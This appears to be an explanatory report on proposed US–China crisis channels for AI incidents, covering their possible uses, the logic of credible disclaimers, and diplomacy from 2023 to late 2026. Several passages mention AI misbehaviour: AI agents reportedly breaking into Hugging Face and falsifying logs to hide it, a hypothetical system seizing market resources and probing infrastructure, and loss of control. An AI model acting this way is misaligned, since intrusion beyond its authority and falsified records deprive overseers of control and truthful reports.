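# AI Hotlines and Crisis Channels Between States

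## What a crisis line between states does and why one is proposed for AI

A crisis channel is any prearranged way for governments to contact each other quickly about a dangerous event. Nuclear powers have kept such channels since the Cold War, and armed forces use them to keep accidents at sea or in the air from escalating. In the past few years, researchers and later officials have proposed one for artificial intelligence, mostly between the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems.

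In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl (2024) notes that the US military plans to deploy thousands of autonomous systems. One of them could malfunction in the South China Sea, or lose contact with the rest of its swarm, a group of uncrewed craft that coordinate with each other and need little human steering. The crew of a nearby Chinese ship would see an American military machine behaving strangely, perhaps heading straight for them. Washington would know this was a fault, but the crew and their commanders in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would not. Ruhl argues that the US military would want to tell the PLA quickly that the machine's behavior was unintended.

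### Four jobs for a line

The message in Ruhl's case is a denial of intent. With the same broken drone, one government could also call the other to warn it of danger, ask it a question, or coordinate a response. These calls require rather different things from whoever answers.

A warning is the simplest. Washington tells Beijing that a drone at a certain position has stopped responding and may cross a shipping lane in ten minutes. For this to work, somebody at the other end has to be awake, understand the message and be able to pass it on to the ships. That person doesn't have to trust the Americans very far, because a captain who moves aside for a false alarm loses only a little time. (A dishonest government could use false warnings to clear a stretch of water, but probably not more than once or twice.)

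A disclaimer needs the other side to believe it, and that is much harder, since a government that had ordered an attack would also like to call it an accident. A little probability shows how much this matters:

odds of an attack after the call = odds before the call × (chance that an attacker would send this message ÷ chance that an innocent caller would send it)

Suppose the PLA duty officer thinks, before the phone rings, that attack and accident are equally likely, and that an innocent caller would always report an accident. If every attacker would report an accident too, the officer learns nothing from the call. If only one attacker in five would, the odds of an attack fall from 1:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%. These numbers are invented, but in general a disclaimer is informative only to the extent that an attacker would be reluctant to send it.

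A good disclaimer includes something an attacker would not want to give away. Washington could send the drone's exact position and heading and say that the PLA is free to disable it. That would ruin a real attack. If the drone had simply malfunctioned, Washington would lose the drone, along with some secrets if the PLA recovered it.

Governments also use crisis lines to deny hostile intent when no accident has happened. According to Ruhl, US defence officials learned in 2020 that the PLA feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, reportedly used the military phone link between the two countries to reassure his Chinese counterpart, and allegedly promised to call ahead if an attack were coming.

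Beijing might also call first and ask whether the drone is under anyone's control. Answering requires a person who knows or can find out within minutes, and a government willing to let that person speak. An American officer who admits that the control link failed tells a rival's military something useful about American equipment. If he refuses to answer, or takes an hour, the PLA will draw its own conclusions from that.

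Coordination is the most demanding use of a crisis line. In Ruhl's second scenario, which involves no military hardware, China learns that the leading civilian AI laboratory of a third country has trained a highly advanced system. The system has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked with critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act together. Both ends of the line would need people with the authority to act and enough technical knowledge to agree on what is happening. They would also need some idea of what to do, such as halting trading or pressing the third country to cut the laboratory's power. Ruhl leaves the choice of response open, and it looks like the hardest part of the problem. Without a plan made beforehand, the two governments could do little on the line beyond sharing their alarm.

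The official idea that American and Chinese negotiators discussed in September 2026, as reporters described it, was near the easier end of this range. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the system could carry warnings of rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, and notices that an autonomous system had done something the other side could mistake for an attack. Neither kind of message strictly requires a reply.

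### Hotlines, notification channels and dialogues

A hotline is a crisis channel kept ready for urgent two-way contact, by voice or text, between named offices. In principle it can do all four jobs.

The usual model for a crisis line is the link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic cables between the two capitals had routinely taken several hours, according to an article in China-US Focus. The link was a teletype, not the red telephone of popular memory, and because it carried text, each side had time to translate a message and think before replying. Leaders used it during the Six Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

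It is hard to tell how much good such lines have done. Ruhl concedes that most crisis communications are classified, and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. The remaining evidence is a handful of publicly known cases, like Milley's call, in which a line appears to have eased tensions.

A notification channel is more modest and carries a predefined kind of warning, with or without a duty to reply. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends a voluntary notification channel limited to factual, technical information about an incident. The channel would exclude attribution (the question of who is responsible for an attack), and states would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. These limits suit a warning well but a disclaimer less well,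 because "this was our system and nobody ordered it" is already a claim about who is responsible, and in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident was hostile.

Any such channel needs a trigger, an agreed description of the events that permit or oblige a government to use it. A trigger might resemble Elmgren and Koh's definition of an AI incident: a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse. The stray drone in the South China Sea may or may not qualify, because it endangers a ship, but a threat to one ship may not require a large-scale response. If two governments judged this differently, one would expect a call that the other would not think to make. The channel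 also needs a point of contact on each side, a named office or person that sends and receives messages.

Governments would have to settle such details, and they could do so in a standing dialogue, in which the same offices meet regularly to agree on rules and build contacts before a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take as a precedent the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They think the two countries can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. A scheduled meeting can't help while a drone is bearing down on a ship, but governments can use one to decide in advance which office answers and what its staff should take the word "malfunction" to mean.

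Diplomats call all of these confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as advance notice or a contact list that are meant to reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding.

Track II dialogues are talks between unofficial experts from two or more countries. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says the participants usually come from universities, business and civil society. Track 1.5 talks also include officials, who attend in a private capacity. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) places this format between formal diplomacy and unofficial exchange. Experts at either kind of meeting can draft a trigger or test an idea that their governments aren't ready to endorse, but they can't answer a hotline. The Asialink article values their work but argues that nothing substitutes for governments talking directly.

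### What is different about AI

The drone in the South China Sea is an easy case in one respect. It belongs to the US military, so the officer who makes the call can ask his own chain of command what happened. The same is true of nuclear weapons, which the Cold War agreements covered. But the most capable general-purpose AI models come from frontier developers, the companies that train them, and the government may be among the last to find out when one of their systems goes wrong.

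Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary on the planned US–China channel, argue that the leading companies in both countries do not provide the information it would need. So before Washington can warn Beijing about a company's system, people at the company have to notice the problem, decide that it is serious and tell an official with access to the line. If any of them is slow, or hesitates because of the share price, the warning arrives late or never.

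Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that this could cause confusion. They would start setting up the channel anyway, because that takes time and the risks are growing quickly. This seems reasonable for warnings, since a government that hears of only half the incidents can still pass those on. The argument is weaker for disclaimers and questions, because a government that speaks without knowing the facts can do damage.

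The company may not know the facts either. Investigators depend on logs, the records that software normally keeps of what it did and when. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. VOA, citing Reuters, says the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. An official explaining such an event to a foreign government could honestly say only that, as far as the company can tell, nobody ordered it. If that turns out to be wrong, the foreign government will find the next denial harder to believe.

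American developers have promised to watch their models more closely. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting with the developers on 3 December 2026 that the companies would announce a process for internal controls by the end of the month. The controls are meant to ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The deadline is only for announcing the process, so it will be some time before outsiders can judge whether the controls would give an official reliable facts during a crisis.

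Another case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. A government that apologises for a stray aircraft can usually order the pilot home, but operators who have lost control of an AI system have no equivalent order to give. The honest message is that nobody meant this to happen and nobody can stop it yet. That message is a disclaimer, a warning and quite possibly a request for help, and it is embarrassing to send to a rival.

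An accident with AI can also look just like a deliberate cyberattack. An AI agent that enters a foreign network without permission may use the same methods as a human intruder and leave the same traces, and the network's defenders see the break-in long before they can work out a motive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental, AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in China and the traffic came from an American company's servers, neither the damage nor the American address would show Chinese investigators that it was an accident.

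The danger in this is misattribution, where one state mistakes an accident or a third party's act for a deliberate act by the other. Distrust makes this more likely. According to the China-US Focus article, which is mainly about faked video and other synthetic content in a crisis, people assume the worst about anything unclear when trust is low. If the other state promptly denied acting deliberately, investigators would at least have another explanation to consider before settling on the worst one.

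AI also makes the disclaimer less convincing. Now that agents break into systems without anyone's order, a government that did order an attack has a better excuse. In the formula above, more attackers would be willing to report an accident, so the fraction moves towards 1 and the listener learns less from the call. As with the drone, the remedy is to send evidence with the claim. But for a cyber incident, the evidence may be a company's logs, which the company may not want to share and the agent may have altered.

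Speed is another difficulty, and a crisis line may be the wrong tool for it. Ruhl notes that Chinese experts write of a "battlefield singularity" and Western experts of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting that moves at machine speed and escapes human control. Tom's Hardware describes a sequence both governments are said to fear, in which an autonomous weapon or cyber system responds to a provocation before any human has considered it and sets off an automated response from the other side. Officials can't stop an exchange by phone if it ends in seconds. They can help if they talk before it starts, or if both militaries keep a person in the decision chain who has time to take a call and the power to hold fire.

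Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to establish a channel for AI incidents, and on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious ones, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The public statements known up to early December do not say who runs it, what triggers it or whether it works yet. (The White House text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, speaks of "SI incidents". SI is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence in official texts since September, and it does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

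## Government talks from Woodside in 2023 to Shenzhen in 2026

Officials in Washington and Beijing took almost three years to get from a promise to talk about AI to a promise of a crisis channel. For most of that time, each government published its own summary, called a readout, after each meeting. A point that appears in both readouts is about as well supported as anything in this history. A point that only one government reported is less certain, and a remark by one official on television is less certain still.

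### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed to establish government talks on AI when they met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, California. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives no agenda, date or list of offices for the talks.

Officials held those talks in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Xu and Yang reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024) that both sides called the meeting constructive.

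The talks produced little in writing. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two governments issued separate readouts and produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, called the outcomes "modest" in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Geneva meeting stalled and call for both countries to send senior officials and technical experts next time.

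Kyle Chan gave VOA the example of an accidental cyberattack on a hospital. If one had hit a Chinese city a month after Geneva, Chinese diplomats would have known the names of a few Americans who worked on AI, which would have been of some use. But neither government had announced an office to take calls about such incidents, or said which events would justify a call. Nobody has reported whether the delegations privately exchanged phone numbers.

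Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts. It was the most concrete statement about AI that the two countries had agreed on up to then.

The Lima statement is also narrow. It covers the decision to launch, but leaves both militaries free to use AI in systems that inform that decision, such as those that detect incoming missiles. A president could still decide to launch because a computer falsely reported an attack. Chinese experts don't expect the rule to become much wider. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept.

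The Lima commitment also created no means of communication. It does help a crisis line indirectly, because if both presidents keep their word, a person will be there to take the call, at least in a crisis involving nuclear weapons. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the commitment.

### Two years without a meeting

In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, first published in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, Xiao (2026) points out that the two governments had held no formal dialogue on AI in the two years since the Geneva talks of May 2024. The Lima meeting fell within this period, but it was between presidents and had a long agenda. Trump took office in January 2025, and the Americans who had gone to Geneva had worked for Biden, so the two sides had to rebuild even their personal contacts.

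Chinese experts were among the first to call for restarting the official talks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, mentioned the agreement on 19 May in reply to a question at a daily briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the talks would deal with "best practices" for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. Neither man mentioned a hotline for incidents in these remarks.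 In July, MacCarthy and Schonander were still calling the dialogue "proposed".

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not yet done so. The victim was not Chinese, so Washington had no obvious reason to call Beijing. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, American officials would have had no AI channel to use and would have had to go through the embassy, or through a military or cyber link designed for other purposes.

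The talks from 2023 to mid-2026 hardly worked as a crisis channel. The public record does not show that the two governments had a point of contact in each capital or a shared understanding of when to call. Officials who met in Geneva may have phoned each other privately later, but they would have been relying on personal contacts, which are lost when someone changes jobs.

Neither the Geneva talks nor the Lima meeting produced a hotline, but both were reasonable steps to take before building one. Geneva showed that American and Chinese officials could discuss AI face to face, and Lima showed that their presidents could agree on one specific limit.

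### Bessent's proposal in New York

The idea of an incident line entered the official record on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The two men lead their countries' trade negotiations, and the meeting was a round of trade consultations, but Xinhua's report was headlined *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Economic officials were now running the AI talks, which diplomats and security officials had run in 2024.

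According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to count as national security threats. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中美同意建立AI对话机制* that the two sides discussed a notification mechanism with the same threshold, along with a proposal for a regular dialogue.

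Bessent went further on CNBC the next day. He announced that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an "incident line". The news report *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him on what would come next:

- The two governments would discuss protocols, so that they could agree on what the leading dangers are.
- As candidates he named uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and "cyber non-state actors".
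- Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

The plan sets up the line before there is agreement on what it is for. Someone could still call without an agreed trigger, but this order means that on 21 September the American negotiator regarded the definition of an incident as unsettled.

Bessent's examples are politically easy to discuss. A terrorist group with a stolen model threatens both countries, and neither has to apologise for it. A runaway agent is more awkward, because it would probably belong to an American or a Chinese company. In the same interview, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident and said that the laboratories can slow down whenever they like. On that basis, an American official calling Beijing could admit that an American system had caused the damage but deny that the American government had intended it. The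 official in Beijing might reasonably ask why the government had not made the company slow down. Bessent's list omits stray military drones, although reporters had described notices about such systems as part of the discussion.

*中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), from the state-run China Media Group, calls the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. When both governments referred to the "next" exchange in the summit documents, they were counting from New York and no longer included the Geneva talks.

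### The two texts from Washington

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 25th, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) still wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House posted its account, *Fact Sheet* (2026), at 11:29 that night, Washington time. The Chinese Foreign Ministry published a list of eight points on the 26th.

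The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the American passage word for word. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is an official English version of the Chinese text and lists AI seventh.

| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September (official English) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
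| Do the talks exist yet? | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

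The two texts match almost exactly on the channel. This is the summit's main achievement on a crisis line, since both governments had now promised one in writing for the first time. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, but in both texts the channel was still to be established.

The Chinese original, as published in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the phrase 人工智能事件的沟通渠道, "a communication channel for AI incidents". The word for incident, 事件, covers many kinds of events, whereas 事故 would have limited the channel to accidents. The word "hotline" came from the press and appears in neither text, so the promised channel could be either a hotline or only a notification channel, as those terms were used earlier.

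The American text calls for a meeting "by November", and the Chinese text for one in November. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text, while one in late November satisfies the Chinese text, and also the American one if "by November" includes November itself. The Chinese original also uses 对话 ("dialogue") where the English versions have "exchange", so it is somewhat harder to count a few sentences between presidents as the promised event.

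The difference over the name is more noticeable but probably less important. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Chinese text still uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless to the channel as long as the people on duty know that both terms mean the same thing. Otherwise, someone in Beijing might think "SI incident" covers only AI smarter than humans, and fail to call about incidents like those that have happened so far.

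Neither text explains how the channel would work. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give the other. Lianhe Zaobao reached the same conclusion about both governments in *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块*. The article also cites Richardson, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint, who told AFP that the channel may turn out to be just a hotline and that the difficulty lies in deciding what to report. He thought it could serve as a first line of defence but was unlikely to grow into a broad international framework.

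The leaders spoke more warmly about AI than they wrote about it. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries compete over AI but have more reason to cooperate, and that they should jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control. In the same account, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later presented some of this as agreed, saying the leaders would make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent misuse (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). The White House passage on AI contains no promise to prevent misuse together.

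Meanwhile, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. On the Saturday after the summit, Trump said that the United States did not want to integrate its AI development with China's and intended to keep its lead. These positions are compatible with a crisis line, which rivals need more than friendly states do, but they suggest that Washington wants a channel for messages and will resist attaching rules to it.

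The two militaries promised, in an addendum to the Chinese list, to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports this promise alongside the AI channel and quotes analysts who valued the summit mainly for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Neither government has said whether the memorandum will deal with AI.

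### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment.

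The exchange on testing was new compared with the September texts. It could help the channel because if American and Chinese evaluators measure a model's ability to break into computers in similar ways, a warning that a dangerous model has escaped will mean roughly the same thing in both countries. But Bessent called the exchange an expectation, and no Chinese text from the summits mentions it. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), its account of the speech, that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was still being set up almost seven weeks after the summit.

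Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They talked for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. In a sentence on AI, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese state media presented this as Xi's view and did not list it among the two sides' agreements.

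Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department imposed new export controls restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these controls among the things that could strain the détente.

Trump and Xi also held a three-way meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration, the three governments reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence about human control, with Russia added, but the summary of it in Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) does not mention AI.

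On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this.

If Bessent is right, the leaders went far beyond Lima, from one decision about nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. It is hard to know what that would require, since a commander who sends out a swarm of drones has been involved even if no human then approves each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Bessent gave no such limits. Xi's sentence about human control is the closest match on the Chinese side, but it does not refer specifically to armed forces. Bessent's claim may well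 reflect something the two leaders said to each other, but planners in either military would be unwise to count on it until one of the governments puts it in writing.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of the month, which may have been either the Shenzhen summit itself or a separate session of the negotiating teams. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House meant the summit, and Bessent had named Shenzhen as the place where officials would next discuss protocols. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN, states that the two sides formally confirmed a session for 27 November, were preparing for it through the trade consultation mechanism, and were in contact about the agenda and participants.

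The only source for that date is a UDN report, which was published beforehand and names no official who confirmed it, so it is unclear whether the teams met on the 27th. Separate talks matter because the presidents can't write a protocol in an hour that must also cover topics from Iran to soybeans. If officials did not meet separately in November, in Shenzhen or elsewhere, the definitions that Bessent postponed in September are probably still missing.

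As part of the same diplomacy, the two leaders chartered the Board of Trade in May and put it into operation in September. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced this within a week. Since these governments sometimes publicise a mechanism when it starts working, the lack of a similar announcement about the AI incident channel is evidence that it wasn't ready. The evidence is weak, because governments have better reasons to be discreet about a crisis line than about a committee on tariffs.

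Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Reports of the planned meeting give no AI agenda for it. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so the summit looks unlikely to produce a hotline for the whole group. The two presidents could still use the meeting to announce who answers the hotline between their own countries.

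### Where the agreement stands

Both governments have put these points in writing:

- Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024).
- The two countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in or by November 2026.
- They will establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

These points rest on one side's word, or on a single report:

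- Xi accepts the term "super intelligence" (the White House and Trump).
- The leaders agreed to prevent the misuse of AI jointly (Wang Yi).
- The two countries will exchange methods for testing models before release (Bessent).
- Humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI (Bessent).
- The negotiating teams had fixed a session for 27 November (UDN).

Neither government has published:

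- the offices that will send and receive messages, and whether anyone will staff them at night;
- the events that permit or oblige a call, and whether the other side has to reply;
- whether messages will travel by voice or text, and in which language;
- any protocol from the New York talks or from a later session;
- whether anyone has tested the channel or used it.

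## Why agreement took almost three years and remains incomplete

About thirty-four months passed between the promise made at Woodside to hold talks and the promise made in Washington to set up a channel. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks for nearly fifteen of those months, until the American developer Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

People who took part in the talks or followed them give five explanations for the delay: the two sides meant different things by AI risk, they sent mismatched delegations to Geneva, Beijing tied the talks to American export controls, the Trump administration at first saw little need for talks, and neither government had a domestic body ready to run a hotline. Several of these can be true at once, but each explains some parts of the thirty-four months better than others. The reasons for the delay may also differ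 from the reasons the agreement remains vague.

### Different ideas of the danger

The fullest account of the Geneva meeting is in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), published the week of Trump's visit to Beijing. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials expected AI to spread through their economy as a set of practical applications, so American talk of systems escaping control seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to China.

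In early 2024, before Geneva, several analysts told Axios that the two countries couldn't even agree on what they were trying to solve (*What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*). The disagreement may also extend to terrorism. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists with AI-made weapons, because the enemy they have in mind is the United States. Sheehan himself called the idea half-baked, and Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, told him it was wrong.

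Sullivan's account also contains evidence against this explanation. In private, he said, Xi and Wang Yi seemed to accept that the technology required some cooperation, and they authorised the talks, but they felt much less urgency than the Americans. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that Beijing was ever as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. If he is right, some of the misunderstanding was a bargaining position. (Sullivan and Remler are both Americans who worked for Biden. A Chinese delegate might describe the same meeting very differently.)

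Chinese views have since moved closer to American ones, at least in published documents. A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, according to The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But in September 2026 Bessent left the list of leading dangers for later talks. The disagreement probably delayed the talks in 2024, and it still hinders agreement on a trigger.

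### The delegations at Geneva

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure at Geneva partly on the choice of delegates. They say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. The Chinese officials included a diplomat responsible for North America, to whom the Americans would have had to explain technical risks such as a model deceiving its testers.

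But governments choose their delegations, and Beijing may have sent diplomats because it wanted a diplomatic argument. Seth Center, who led the State Department's side, takes roughly this view in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), an interview with NPR. He found his Chinese counterparts professional and courteous, but thought they had decided to seek geopolitical advantage. If so, better-matched teams would probably still have failed to agree, even though their discussion would have been better informed.

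Bessent and He Lifeng, who agreed on the incident line in 2026, are economic officials, so the lead negotiators didn't need technical expertise to make that promise. They had comparable rank and were able to meet through an existing negotiation. Engineers will matter more when someone has to write down what counts as an incident.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips needed to train powerful AI models and to the machines that make those chips. At Geneva, according to the people who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side quickly turned the conversation to these controls, which Beijing regarded as an attempt to hold China back. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability.

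China's suspicion is understandable, because the United States is inviting it to discuss the dangers of AI while denying it the best chips on the grounds that Chinese AI is dangerous. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in Track II talks, told the reporter Laurie Chen that China probably hopes the United States will distinguish AI governance from technological containment.

If the export controls had been the decisive obstacle, loosening them should have helped and leaving them unchanged should have prevented an agreement. Trump loosened them twice in 2025, allowing Nvidia to sell China its H20 chip in July and the more powerful H200 in December, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts. No AI talks followed, but this is weak evidence about Beijing because Washington wasn't asking for talks that year.

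Most of the restrictions were still in force when the two governments agreed on a dialogue in May 2026 and a channel in September. Chip controls were notably absent from the May summit, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Before the September summit ended, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that his side had taken export controls on national security grounds "off the table" in that week's trade talks. Kyle Chan said in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) that he found the silence strange, since Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden.

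Chan thinks Beijing has grown more confident that it can make its own chips. The same article cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. Chinese negotiators may also have always treated the controls as a bargaining point and dropped the issue once they wanted a calmer relationship. Both explanations fit the record, since the controls helped derail the talks in 2024, but by 2026 Beijing was willing to promise a channel without getting them lifted.

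### Washington's lack of interest in 2025

Sullivan said he advised the incoming Trump team to pick up the AI dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. Gewirtz remembers Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocking AI safety. Both men worked for Biden and may be biased, but later events are consistent with their accounts. Trump and Xi met in October 2025 without starting an AI dialogue. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments were considering one, which would have been the first AI-specific engagement under the Trump administration, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

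This is the best explanation for the longest stretch of the delay, but it can't account for Geneva. The new administration inherited one unproductive meeting and a sentence about nuclear weapons, not a working channel. Distrust of such talks also extended beyond Trump's party. In May 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and feared that a channel would lead to theft of intellectual property.

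### No office ready to run a line

In early 2024 China's leading AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had no clear American counterpart, Axios reported. By the spring of 2026 Bessent was in charge on the American side. A Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, had joined the discussions about a channel, but Beijing had not yet formally designated a lead official.

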